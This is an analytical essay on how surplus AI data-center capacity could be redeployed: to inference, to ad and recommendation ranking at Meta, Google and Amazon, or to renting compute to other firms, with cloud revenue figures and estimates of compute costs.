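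Users also expect the service to work at all hours. A site without backup generators can still serve them if software can redirect requests to another site with spare capacity when the power fails. Demand also varies during the day. DeepSeek needed 2,224 GPUs at its peak and moved machines to research and training at night. A company that also does research and training can therefore keep its chips busier than one that only serves users.

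### Why training has come to resemble inference

Until about 2024, most training computation went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in enormous collections of existing text. In two newer methods, the model writes text itself. In reinforcement learning, it makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing a program or a proof. Software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In synthetic data generation, a model writes examples for another model to learn from. Microsoft built Fairwater to run both methods, among other jobs.

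When a model generates attempts during reinforcement learning, it is doing inference. At DeepSeek's measured rates, generating a token takes almost as much GPU time as training on it, so generation would take about 45% of the time in a simple run. If the model trained on only half of its attempts, the share would rise to more than 60%. The real share varies with the length of the attempts and the time spent checking them, but at these rates a training cluster can spend half its time on the same kind of work it would do for customers.

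Much of that work doesn't need the expensive network either, because the attempts don't depend on each other. In 2025 the startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning while GPUs around the world generated the attempts over ordinary internet connections. The learning step still needs close coordination, and so does pre-training, which the laboratories still do. Guthrie said Microsoft had tried to increase training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months.

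A lab that uses reinforcement learning heavily already has the software to run its model at scale, and has reason to buy chips with plenty of fast memory. To switch the cluster to serving customers, it mainly has to change where the requests come from. It loses some efficiency because chatbot users can't wait as long for answers as a training program can, so it has to process requests in smaller batches.

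### Nadella's fungible fleet

Nadella has made this flexibility a rule for how Microsoft builds, telling Patel that the company needed "fungibility of the fleet" across training, data generation and inference. A cluster might train a model, then generate data and later serve customers. Much of the difficulty is in the software, which has to switch a machine from one job to another without leaving it idle. Microsoft also links its Fairwater sites and older AI supercomputers through a dedicated network, for which it laid more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year. This lets a very large job use several sites, while smaller ones can run wherever there is capacity.

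He was explaining Microsoft's decision in the second half of 2024 to give up a number of sites that it had planned to lease. Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took some of them, and Microsoft lost its place as the fastest builder as a result of the decision. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis and the second interviewer, had expected Microsoft to reach 12 to 13 GW by 2028. After Microsoft pulled back, he expected about 9.5 GW.

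Nadella preferred to add some capacity with each generation of Nvidia chips, partly because Nvidia had begun to release new generations faster and each needs different power and cooling. A company that built everything at once would be stuck with one generation for four or five years of depreciation. He also wanted capacity in more places, including Europe, India and the United Arab Emirates, where customers or governments require local computing.

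Nadella was also concerned that if a hyperscaler shaped its network around one model, a new model design could make the layout obsolete. He gave the example of a breakthrough like mixture-of-experts, in which each token uses only part of the model. For similar reasons, he wanted Microsoft to serve many smaller customers rather than become a host for a single AI company. He expected to make much of the profit from the databases, storage and ordinary computing that these customers would also buy.

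Fairwater fits this policy only at the level of the whole fleet. Each building is designed around one generation of Nvidia racks, and Microsoft gets its flexibility by building the next one differently. By passing up capacity, Microsoft probably also lost some sales, since it still had more demand than it could supply in October 2026. Nadella said Microsoft wanted to change the type, location and timing of its capacity, not to build less for its own sake.

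Dwarkesh Patel asked Microsoft's Satya Nadella what a hyperscaler should do if it thought the AI that OpenAI's Sam Altman expects in three years would not arrive until 2040. Nadella said it should set aside computing power for research, treat that as an R&D expense and increase it steadily. He said the rest of its computing power should follow demand. The company could build somewhat early, but only with a credible plan for using the capacity. Under this policy, a company with long timelines would still build AI data centers, and how many it built would depend mostly on its sales forecasts.

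### How portable the chips are

Nvidia's GPUs are the easiest accelerators to move from training to inference, because almost every model and serving program already runs on them. Nadella called them "the general-purpose thing" and noted that Google and Amazon buy them despite designing their own chips. He argued that a company introducing a new accelerator must compete even with Nvidia's previous generation. It must also either have its own model to keep the chip in use or subsidize customers to use it.

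Google both trains and runs Gemini on its TPUs, so it can move them between the two jobs without persuading anyone else to adapt their software. Other customers have to prepare their models for Google's compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, and may have to rewrite any parts they tuned for Nvidia chips. More than 100 significant customers now use TPUs, according to *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026).

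Google's newest TPUs come in two versions, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. An 8t can still run a finished model, but Google would hardly have paid to develop two chips if one did both jobs equally well. So at least one large buyer's hardware is becoming more specialized, even though the work of training has become more like inference. A surplus of 8t chips would lose more value in a switch to inference than a surplus of GPUs would.

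Amazon uses its Trainium chip for inference as well as training, despite the name. Trainium also needs its own software, and Amazon has no model as widely used as Gemini, so it depends more than Google does on other companies being willing to adapt their software, which many have agreed to do. 鲍 reports that revenue commitments for Trainium and Graviton, Amazon's own CPU, have grown more than twentyfold in a year. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own cloud at the end of 2027, and Google has already begun placing TPUs in customers' data centers.

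Portability may matter less if a few models handle most of the work. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Amazon's Andy Jassy expects six to eight models to become capable of at least 95% of workloads within two to three years. Engineers would then need to adapt only those models to Trainium or the TPU to make the chips useful to nearly everyone. But the chips' owner would need permission from the companies that own the models, unless some of the models were open. GPU owners also need permission to run closed models, but many more open models already work on GPUs.

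### How much inference customers are buying

The cloud companies' October 2026 results show current demand for this capacity, although none of them reports inference separately. Microsoft reported quarterly Azure revenue for the first time, at $33.2 billion (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*). The table also lists each company's order backlog, the value of contracts for services it has not yet delivered. The backlogs for Microsoft and Amazon come from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release and 鲍. Google's backlog is 3.7 trillion, apparently in yuan (王 2026, *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜*), which the table converts at seven to the dollar.

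| July–September 2026 | Revenue, $ billions | Growth in a year | Increase, $ billions | Backlog, $ billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 46.0 | 39% | 13.0 | 578 |
| Azure | 33.2 | 48% | 10.8 | 677, all Microsoft commercial contracts |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103% | 15.5 | about 530 |
| Total | 109.9 | 56% | 39.3 | about 1,790 |

The three businesses together brought in $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion at an annual rate. That increase is a rough upper limit on how much their AI sales to outsiders grew, because it also includes conventional cloud services and Google's sales of TPU systems. But cloud revenue leaves out the inference that companies do for their own products. Subscriptions to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, are separate from Azure's sales. Copilot had 30 million paid seats by June 2026, up from 20 million three months earlier, according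 to Herrera.

Customers want more computing capacity than the companies can deliver. Jassy said in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. *Amazon earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by October customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of the year and most of the next. Amazon was installing more than 6,000 AI chips a day, and D'Innocenzio quotes Jassy as saying that customers were taking up the new capacity almost as fast. Jassy expects AWS to grow by about 40% in each of the next two years.

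These statements come from sellers who benefit from reporting high demand, but rapid revenue growth supports them. It is less clear how much of the shortage comes from people using finished models. Haranas reports that more than 2,600 customers each used at least 100 billion tokens on Google's Gemini Enterprise in the past year, and that about 75 of them used at least 10 trillion each. The whole group therefore used at least a quadrillion tokens. At the rate DeepSeek achieved in 2025, about 6,400 GPUs could process that many tokens in a year. Amazon installs roughly that many accelerators in a day.

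That figure is a minimum, and the real load is probably much higher. The largest customers may use much more than 10 trillion tokens, Google's best models probably need more computation than DeepSeek's, and the count leaves out Google's consumer products. But even a load a hundred times larger would need only 640,000 such GPUs, which would take less than four months to install at Amazon's pace. An efficient operator can serve very many ordinary requests with a small part of the capacity under construction. To fill the rest, customers would need to use bigger models, have them reason for longer, or run agents that work for hours.

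### End users and AI laboratories

Some of the largest orders come from companies that develop models. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion in total, with $44.9 billion going to Microsoft, at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110.0 billion to Amazon. If the September backlogs included all of this, Anthropic would account for nearly a quarter of Google's, about a fifth of Amazon's and 7% of Microsoft's.

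OpenAI is the larger customer at Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in $10 billion of revenue in the September quarter, 11% of Microsoft's total. If all of that counted toward Azure, OpenAI would account for 30% of Azure's sales. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an analysis that puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%.

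Part of what a laboratory spends on computing goes to answering its customers' requests. Comparing its revenue with its spending gives a rough idea of how much goes to other uses. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) discusses a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI told investors its annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. That is a little over $12 billion a quarter, and the $10 billion that went to Microsoft is about four fifths of it.

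Part of that $10 billion may be Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales, and OpenAI's figure leaves out sales through cloud partners. Still, OpenAI also rents computing from other companies and has staff to pay. Its customers could hardly be covering all of this, so investors must be paying for some of the computing, including training and free use of ChatGPT. Free use is real demand, but it can help cover the cost of a data center only if someone finds a way to make money from it, perhaps through advertising.

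Amazon gives the most direct evidence of demand from ordinary businesses. Its Bedrock service sells access to models from several developers, and Millward reports it processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier. Spending on it by Fortune 500 companies grew nearly sevenfold. Jassy says inference makes up "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. This share may include some training work, because a lab generating text for reinforcement learning can look much like any other inference customer.

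Suppose inference takes 60% of the AI capacity in the cloud and training takes 40%. If the laboratories stopped training, inference would have to grow by two thirds to fill the freed machines, and by more to fill any new ones. At Bedrock's recent growth rate, filling the freed machines would take only a few months. But laboratories would be most likely to stop training when investors had lost confidence in AI, and many customers might then be cutting their own use. The sudden extra supply would also push down the price of inference, so even fully used machines could earn much less than their owners had planned.

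## Using the capacity for recommendations and advertising

A company that moves spare accelerators to ranking posts and ads doesn't have to find customers for AI. Shops, app makers and consumer brands pay for the ads, and most of them would keep advertising if the AI laboratories lost their investors. This is probably the fallback use least exposed to an AI slump, although a slump that led to a recession would cut advertising budgets too. The hardware also suits the work much better than it would have ten years ago. It is harder to establish how much more hardware the ranking systems could use before the extra revenue stopped covering the cost.

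### From tens of millions of ads to one

When someone opens Instagram, Meta has a fraction of a second to choose an ad from tens of millions. It can't run its best model on all of them, so it narrows the list in stages, using more computation per ad as the list gets shorter.

Retrieval cuts the list to a few thousand ads. In a common method, one small neural network turns the person's profile and recent activity into a set of numbers, and another does the same for each ad. Ads whose numbers are close to the person's are likely matches. The system can calculate the ads' numbers in advance, so when the request arrives it only has to search an index. Early ranking then scores these ads with a small model and keeps perhaps a few hundred. Final ranking uses a much larger model to estimate how likely the person is to click on each remaining ad, or to convert, which means doing what the advertiser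 wants, such as buying something or installing an app.

Meta uses these estimates to auction ad space. Leaving aside an adjustment for quality, it multiplies each advertiser's bid by the estimated chance of a conversion, and the highest result wins. Suppose a shoe shop bids $40 for a purchase with an estimated chance of 0.1%, which makes showing the ad worth 4 cents to the shop. A game maker bids $10 for an install with a 0.5% chance, which is worth 5 cents, and wins. If the winner pays roughly what it takes to beat the runner-up, Meta earns 4 cents. A better model might use the fact that this person has been reading about marathons to raise the estimated chance of a shoe purchase to 0.2%. The shop's ad is then worth 8 cents, so the shop wins and Meta earns 5 cents from the same ad space.

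A feed of posts or videos works in much the same way, but without the auction. The model predicts whether a person will watch, like or share each item, and the system combines the predictions into a score. Accelerators are used for retrieval and ranking, since the auction is simple arithmetic that any CPU can handle.

### Why older recommenders left accelerators idle

Until recently, recommenders spent much of their time looking things up in memory, which makes poor use of an accelerator. Facebook's DLRM, published in 2019, is typical. It gives every user, page and product its own row of numbers in a table, and training adjusts those numbers to improve predictions. A table with a billion rows of 128 numbers takes up about 512 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of a Fairwater GPU. For each prediction, the software fetches rows scattered across many such tables, adds some of them together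 and passes the result to a fairly small neural network.

Adding up the rows takes about one operation for every four bytes fetched. A GB200 GPU needs more than 600 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, so those circuits would be idle almost all the time on this work. Engineers also had to split the tables across several chips and move rows between them. In that period Facebook made most of these predictions on CPUs, which have plenty of cheaper memory.

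Newer systems treat a person's history more like a text. Each video watched, post skipped or product bought becomes an item in a sequence, and a transformer compares the items with each other to predict what the person will do next. Most of that work is matrix multiplication, which accelerators do best. These systems still use the tables, but engineers can now use more computing power by lengthening the history or enlarging the model. Surplus GPUs would have been of limited use to Facebook in 2019, but as of 2026 Meta trains and runs its ad models on the same kind of machine as its chatbots.

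### How Meta's ad models fit together

Meta introduced its retrieval system, Andromeda, in December 2024. It ran on Nvidia chips that pair a CPU with a GPU, and Meta reported that it found 6% more of the relevant ads than its predecessor. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta merged the retrieval and early ranking models into one, which raised its measure of ad quality by 14% on Facebook. By October 2026, Andromeda could consider a wider range of each business's products for each person, according to *Meta says its expanded processing capacity is driving ad results* (Hutchinson, 2026).

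Lattice is a shared design for ranking models. Meta used to build separate models for different apps and different goals, such as clicks or app installs. With Lattice, one larger model learns from all of them, so it can use what it has learned elsewhere to rank a type of ad with few recorded purchases. Between 2023 and October 2025 Meta eliminated about a hundred models this way, and it planned to merge another two hundred over the following years.

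GEM, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model, is the largest of Meta's ad models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call it the industry's largest foundation model (a general model that other models build on) for recommendations in *Meta’s Generative Ads Model (GEM)*. Rijo (2026) points out in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps* that Meta has published no parameter count or comparison with rivals to support that claim. The 2026 version learns from all of Meta's ad platforms at once and predicts both clicks and conversions. Meta trains it on thousands of GPUs.

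Meta doesn't use GEM to choose ads directly because, as Susan Li told analysts in October 2025, its size and complexity would make that too expensive. A hypothetical model that uses a trillion parameters for every token needs 2 trillion operations per token. If a person's history fills 1,000 tokens and the model rereads it to score each of 1,000 ads, it processes a million tokens, which takes 400 seconds on a GB200 at full speed. At an assumed rent of $4 an hour, choosing one ad would cost 44 cents. By comparison, Meta's ad revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about 18 cents a day for each of its 3.6 billion daily users.

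A much more efficient design would read the history once and reuse the saved results for every ad. It would process only about 2,000 tokens, which would take 0.8 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent. That would still use up about a quarter of the revenue from someone who sees 50 ads a day, and it would be too slow unless several GPUs shared the work.

So Meta uses GEM as a teacher for the hundreds of smaller models that choose the ads, a technique known as distillation. It works because each raw record contains only a yes or a no, and for purchases it is nearly always a no. The smaller model can learn much more from GEM's estimate that one ad had a 0.3% chance of leading to a purchase and another 0.05%. Meta pays for the large model during training and spreads the cost over every ad that the small ones rank.

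The amount of computation Meta can use for each ad seems to be increasing. By early 2026 the company was using an "adaptive ranking model" that had the complexity of a trillion-parameter language model and responded in under a second, according to Belcourt, an automated summary of Meta's earnings call. The model raised conversions by 1.6% on the main parts of Facebook and Instagram.

The newest part is the Meta Generative Recommender, or GenRecs. Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) says that, instead of scoring every possible ad individually, GenRecs uses a language model that considers the ads' content and the person's preferences together to predict the best ad. Meta deployed the first version in retrieval. Hutchinson reports that GenRecs can work with new ads that few people have seen, because it relies on what an ad is about. A row in a lookup table, by contrast,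 is almost useless until enough people have responded to the ad.

Meta also now runs every public Reels and Feed post on Instagram through a language model to identify its topic and tone, and passes the results to the ranking systems. The model processes each post once, however many people later see it, so it uses very little compute per view. This is ordinary language-model inference, and almost any GPU left over from training could do it.

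### What Meta has measured

Most of the results in the table come from Meta's earnings calls, but those for GEM's introduction and larger cluster come from Rijo. The last column is a judgment based on Meta's descriptions, because the company doesn't separate the effect of extra computing power from the effect of better design.

| Period | Change | Reported gain | Scope | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
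| Q2 2025 | New GEM model for ads | About 5% and 3% more conversions | Instagram and Facebook | Both |
| Q3 2025 | Lattice extended to app ads | Nearly 3% more conversions | App ads | Mostly design |
| Q3 2025 | Andromeda models merged | 14% higher ad quality | Facebook | Mostly design |
| Q3 2025 | Ranking model with more compute and data | More than 2% more conversions | Instagram, in a test | Mostly compute and data |
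| Reported January 2026 | GEM's GPU cluster doubled, new design for learning from sequences | 3.5% more ad clicks; over 1% more conversions | Facebook; Instagram | Both |
| Q2 2026 | Better models of users, combined with GEM and sequence learning | 8.3% more ad clicks; 15.7% more conversions | Facebook | Both |
| Q2 2026 | Language models used to understand preferences | 1% more conversions within apps | Instagram, early pilots | Both |
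| Q2 2026 | Faster inference and a new design for ranking Reels | 0.15% more sessions | Instagram | Mostly design |

These figures can't be added together because they use different measures on different parts of Meta's apps, and some probably overlap. In October 2026 Meta credited GEM with 18.9% more conversions and 12% more clicks across its ads. Rijo notes that Meta didn't say what it was comparing against, over what period, or whether the numbers came from live tests. Meta reports its own successes and has no obligation to mention changes that failed.

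A rise in conversions also may not raise Meta's revenue by the same amount. If advertisers had passed on the whole 15.7% in higher bids, the price of ads on Facebook should eventually have risen by a similar amount. Across all of Meta's apps, the average price rose 12% in the year to that quarter. Susan Li attributed part of that to a better economy and exchange rates, while growth in cheaper regions and formats held it down. Advertisers presumably kept some of the benefit. Some of the extra conversions may also come from people who would have bought the product anyway, in which case the measured gain overstates the benefit to advertisers.

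Still, the revenue growth is large and has lasted. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a* (2026) reports that Meta's ad revenue reached $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with the number of ads shown up 10% and the average price up 14%. In *Meta Earnings*, Morningstar's Khan (2026) attributes the growth to AI improvements in content and ad technology, and believes they are winning Meta a larger share of digital advertising.

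If Khan is right about market share, Meta took some of its gain from other companies. That doesn't affect Meta's decision to buy chips. But if Google, Amazon and Meta all moved spare accelerators into advertising at once, they would partly compete for the same budgets, so their combined gain would be smaller than Meta's results suggest.

### How gains grow with compute

Research on older recommenders gave little reason to buy more hardware for them. In *Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (2022), a study of click prediction at Meta, Ardalani and colleagues found that making DLRM-style models larger had nearly stopped helping, though more data still improved them.

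Two Meta papers from 2024 found that newer recommender designs behave more like language models. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Zhai and colleagues trained models to predict a person's next action from a long history of earlier ones. Quality improved predictably as training compute increased about a thousandfold, up to roughly the amount used for GPT-3. In a live test, their recommender raised a key engagement measure by 12.4%. They also reduced the computation needed to run it by processing the user's history once for many candidates, which let them serve a model 285 times as complex as before.

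In *Wukong*, Zhang and colleagues kept the more traditional kind of input but redesigned the network that combines it. Their model kept improving up to more than 100 billion operations per prediction, while rival designs levelled off. Each time they quadrupled the computation, the prediction error fell by about 0.1%, and they considered even 0.02% significant at Meta's scale. One percent of Meta's ad revenue is now about $2.5 billion a year, so very small improvements can be worth a great deal.

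But a steady gain from each quadrupling means steeply diminishing returns on each dollar. If a company starts with $1 billion of ranking hardware, the first quadrupling costs another $3 billion, the second $12 billion and the third $48 billion, each for about the same improvement. Falling chip prices and better software reduce those amounts but don't change the pattern.

Meta's more recent statements are encouraging but vague. Susan Li said in July 2026 that the company had trained a large model on recommendation data and observed "healthy scaling laws", but she didn't give a curve. The closest thing to a public measurement is from GEM, where Facebook clicks rose 3.5% after Meta doubled the training cluster and introduced a new design. The extra GPUs therefore contributed at most 3.5%, unless the new design made results worse. The Reels result is less encouraging. The release that Meta called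 its largest single ranking improvement to date increased the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%, although time spent and reshares increased more.

Design and compute are hard to separate because a better design can make extra compute more valuable. PPC Land's *meta reports 26 revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* reports that changes to GEM in 2025 doubled the benefit from adding a given amount of data and compute. In November 2025 Meta said it had increased GEM's effective training compute 23-fold by using 16 times as many GPUs and, through software, getting 1.43 times as much useful work from each. Hardware provided most of that increase, but Meta would have had less reason to buy it for the older design.

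Better software can also reduce the need for chips. EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models* (2026) reports that in November AI agents cut the median training compute for selected combinations of ad models and techniques by a factor of four. Meta could use the savings to train more models. But if such gains spread, it could also get many of the same improvements without moving more machines to advertising.

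### Whether the core business is short of compute

In October 2025, Zuckerberg described Meta's core business as starved of computing power. Susan Li said in July 2026 that even the core business was still short of compute, and that Meta had numerous places where more would earn a positive return. Meanwhile, Meta's quarterly capex rose from $19.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $34.9 billion a year later.

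Part of the shortage comes from how Meta chooses to allocate its compute. Zuckerberg told analysts in 2025 that the company was putting a lot of the resources into developing future products, and in July 2026 that it used a substantial amount of its compute to train models. If Meta lost confidence in early superintelligence and cut back on training, engineers in ads and recommendations would have projects ready for the freed machines. To that extent, the claimed shortage supports the idea that Meta could fall back on using the capacity for ads and recommendations.

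Nobody outside Meta knows how many projects are waiting or how much each would earn. Susan Li said in 2025 that Meta plans each year's budget around a list of investments in staff and compute that it expects to pay off. A sensible company funds the best investments first, so the projects still waiting are probably worth less than those already running. A company could also truthfully say it is short of compute whether it needs another 50,000 GPUs or another million.

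Meta has found uses for extra capacity before. Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that the company had fallen behind TikTok in recommending short videos partly because it lacked GPUs. It then ordered about twice as many as it needed to catch up, in case it needed them for something else, which turned out to be language models. Susan Li cites Reels as proof that extra capacity has been extremely valuable. By October 2025, Reels was earning revenue at a rate of more than $50 billion a year, though some of that replaced revenue from other parts of the apps.

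The Reels case shows that the same GPUs can move between recommendations and language models. It is weaker evidence that recommendations could absorb a surplus today. In 2022, Meta was clearly behind a competitor that had shown how much people liked well-chosen videos. Meta also spent $31 billion on capex that year, less than it now spends in a quarter.

Meta's own chips could further reduce the value of surplus GPUs. Its MTIA chips are designed to run ranking and recommendation models (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining MTIA*). If Meta moved a GPU from training to ranking, it would save the price of the MTIA chips needed to do the same work. If MTIA does that work more cheaply, Meta would save less than it paid for the GPU.

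### Google and Amazon

Google has used its TPUs in advertising, search and video for years. In 2019, when it introduced the language model BERT to interpret search queries, it began using them to serve some search results. It also adapted the chips to the older kind of recommender. In a 2023 paper on the TPU v4, Jouppi and colleagues at Google describe small units called SparseCores, which handle table lookups. They make models that depend on lookups run five to seven times as fast, using only about 5% of the chip's area and power. TPUs are therefore better suited than most accelerators to being repurposed for traditional ranking.

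YouTube's recommender is moving towards language models as well. In *PLUM* (2025), He, Heldt and colleagues at Google give each video a short code of tokens, with similar videos sharing parts of their codes. They further train an existing Google language model on what people watch, then have it write the code of the next video to recommend. This model retrieved videos substantially better than a heavily optimized production model built on large lookup tables. Chips bought for Gemini could therefore run YouTube's recommendations with much the same software.

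Amazon's best-documented example is Rufus, the assistant in its shopping app that answers questions about products. Amazon ran it on more than 80,000 of its Trainium and Inferentia chips during Prime Day 2024. In October 2025, Andy Jassy said Rufus was on track to add more than $10 billion a year in sales. That figure is for sales, not profit, and people who ask questions about a product may already be closer to buying it.

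Rufus's 80,000 chips are a lot for one feature, but Amazon now installs that many AI chips in about two weeks, and the newer chips are more powerful. Rufus could grow several times over and still need only a small part of the capacity Amazon is adding.

### How much capacity ranking uses now

No hyperscaler publishes the current share of its AI capacity that goes to recommendations and ads, and the best figures are old. Gupta and colleagues found in a 2020 paper that recommendation models used about four fifths of Facebook's AI inference cycles. At Google, Jouppi and colleagues put recommendation models at 24% of TPU v4 use in October 2022, compared with 57% for transformers, which include language models. Both shares have probably fallen since ChatGPT's release, even if recommendation models now use more computing in total.

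Current statements give only an order of priority for new capacity. Meta puts its superintelligence unit first, and Alphabet puts its AI laboratory and cloud customers first, so ads and recommendations seem to account for a minority of the new spending at both companies.

Training ad models uses little of the capacity. At the rack price of about $36,000 per GPU, even 10,000 GPUs for GEM would cost $360 million, or 1% of Meta's capex in the third quarter of 2026. Meta trains many other ranking models too, but most of any large increase in use would have to come from running models for billions of people.

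That load can be estimated roughly. Zuckerberg says Meta's systems make trillions of recommendations a day. Suppose they make one trillion, take ten from each ranked list, and score 1,000 candidates per list. At 100 billion operations per score, which is near the top of the range in *Wukong*, the scoring would occupy about 77,000 GB200 GPUs running at 30% of full speed. In January 2025, Zuckerberg expected Meta to have more than 1.3 million GPUs by the end of that year. If most of those were H100s, an earlier Nvidia chip about 40% as fast, the ranking load would equal roughly 15% of the fleet. Any of these assumptions could be off several-fold.

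Ranking could use far more hardware than that if Meta were willing to pay for it. Those 77,000 GPUs would cost about $2.8 billion, bought in racks. Models four times as complex would need about 310,000 GPUs, costing about $11 billion. Quadrupling the complexity again would require 1.2 million GPUs, costing about $44 billion, and would reduce the prediction error by another 0.1% if *Wukong*'s results continued to hold.

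## Renting spare capacity to other companies

When a larger ranking model no longer earns back the cost of its hardware, the owner can still rent the chips to another company. The owner doesn't need a product of its own, because the tenant brings the work and pays for the machines whether or not the work succeeds. But the tenant has to want accelerators when the owner doesn't, and most of the companies that rent them in bulk are also in the AI business.

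### Meta's cloud plan

On Meta's October 2025 call, Zuckerberg discussed selling capacity to other companies only as something Meta could do if it had a surplus. By May 2026, he was saying that Meta might enter the cloud business, according to *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute from Meta* (Constantin, 2026).

On 1 July Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a business to sell its excess AI capacity, although the strategy could still change. クラウド Watch's *Metaがクラウド外販事業に進出？* (2026) describes two parts to the plan. Meta would charge customers to use models it hosts, as Amazon does with Bedrock, and it would rent out the machines themselves, as the large neocloud CoreWeave does. The article's headline describes the plan with a Japanese idiom similar to "counting your chickens before they hatch".

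Investors were more enthusiastic. By early afternoon in New York, Meta's shares were up more than 10%, while CoreWeave's had fallen 10.8% and those of Nebius, another neocloud, 12.4% (The News International, 2026, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power*). On 9 July Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg*). Meta's shares rose 6% the next day and 15% over the week (Dina, 2026, *Meta's best week since 2024, explained by one word*).

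Meta was worth roughly $1.4 trillion before the report, so the first day's rise added about $140 billion. If investors had already assumed that Meta could rent out its chips, the news would have given them little reason to pay more for its shares. They had apparently assumed that much of the spending had no good alternative use, or that Zuckerberg would never pursue one. The two neoclouds' share prices fell because Meta is a large customer of both and might now spend less with them while competing for their other customers. So investors expected part of Meta's gain to come at the expense of companies already renting out the same kind of chip.

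The *New York Times* reported on 17 July that Anthropic, a possible first tenant, was in talks to lease computing power from Meta. Constantin calls the talks very preliminary and puts the deal at about $10 billion. The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026) puts it at more than $10 billion, paid monthly over two years, and Milwaukee Sun's *Meta in talks to lease AI computing power to Anthropic* puts it at up to $10 billion over the same period.

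At $5 billion a year, the lease would bring in less than 4% of what Meta plans to spend on capex in 2026. If the rent were $4 per GPU-hour, the lease would cover about 143,000 GPUs, or about a ninth of the 1.3 million that Zuckerberg expected Meta to own by the end of 2025. It would provide useful side income but leave most of Meta's capacity in need of another use.

Larger deals of this kind already exist. Constantin reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for the GPUs at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis that xAI built to train its own models before SpaceX absorbed it. Google also rents GPUs from SpaceX, for $920 million a month. The two deals total about $26 billion a year. Rivals will readily rent capacity built for one laboratory's training, at least while capacity is scarce.

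### What the premium over cost means

On Meta's July 2026 call, Zuckerberg told analysts that the company was getting many offers for its computing power "at a significant premium over what we paid for it". Taken literally, this would mean that Meta could recover more than the full cost of its chips by renting them out. But he didn't say who had made the offers, how long they would run or how large the premium was. "What we paid" may mean the purchase price of the servers alone, or it may include the building and the power. Meta also rents capacity from others, so for some of its computing power the phrase could refer to the rent Meta pays.

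Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JP Morgan, asked why Meta was buying capacity from third parties while others were trying to buy Meta's. Zuckerberg answered that demand for computing power far exceeded supply. He thought it would be foolish for Meta to sell all of its capacity for a short-term profit, because it could earn a multiple of that profit by selling the intelligence it builds on top. He expected margins on selling intelligence to remain significantly higher than those on selling computing power directly.

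In October 2025, renting was Meta's fallback for chips it didn't need, but by July 2026 it had become a way to profit from a shortage. Susan Li said the industry had historically underbuilt for AI, which made existing capacity extremely valuable, and that capacity available soon was generally worth more than capacity available later. The offers are good evidence of what a working cluster could earn in mid-2026, but weak evidence of what it would earn in a surplus, when Meta would need the fallback.

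Li described a more cautious plan for 2028 and beyond, in which Meta intends to construct buildings and networks first and decide on servers once it can see how much capacity it needs. She also said Meta's reach would let it serve valuable AI products whether or not its models were among the best. Both remarks are some evidence against reading the spending as a bet on superintelligence, although Li, as an executive, has reason to reassure shareholders.

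The lease talks could be evidence about timeline beliefs. A company whose leaders were sure that superintelligence was two years away would be unlikely to rent scarce chips to a leading rival for those two years. If Meta signed, it would be mild evidence that its leaders were less sure than that, or that they thought the money would help Meta build more capacity than it gave up.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that Meta had signed a lease for its computing power. In mid-September, *Meta Is About to Become Mega Cloud Operator* (Duprey, 2026) still described the cloud business as a future one. Gerut's account of the October results doesn't mention any sales of computing power, and Meta's revenue leaves little room for them. Everything other than advertising, including smart glasses and paid messaging on WhatsApp, brought in about $1.4 billion in the second quarter and about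 $1.5 billion in the third. A $10 billion lease over two years would have added $1.25 billion a quarter, so no lease of that size can have been running for most of the third quarter.

Meta has made more progress with the first half of its plan. In July it opened a paid API for its Muse Spark model and offered the model to American developers through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. In October it released Muse Wonder, which Gerut calls its first frontier model. Meta also increasingly needs the income, because its free cash flow, the cash left after capex, fell from $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $2.1 billion a year later.

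### What a landlord needs

A company that has only run its own programs must build a good deal before it can rent its machines to others. Normally, only Meta employees run programs on Meta's servers. Meta's Twine system assigns these programs to machines and runs them in containers, which share one operating system on each server. Containers waste little computing power, but a flaw in the shared operating system can let one program read another's data.

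A public cloud has to assume that some customers will try to attack others. It normally gives each customer a virtual machine with its own operating system, encrypts each customer's files under separate keys, and wipes the memory before another customer uses it. This is harder with accelerators, because customers want direct access to the chips and to the fast network between them. The owner has to divide that network so that no customer can read or slow another's traffic. It also has to check that a departing customer hasn't altered the firmware, the low-level software stored on each device. Amazon spent years moving much of this work onto separate cards in its servers, a system it calls Nitro.

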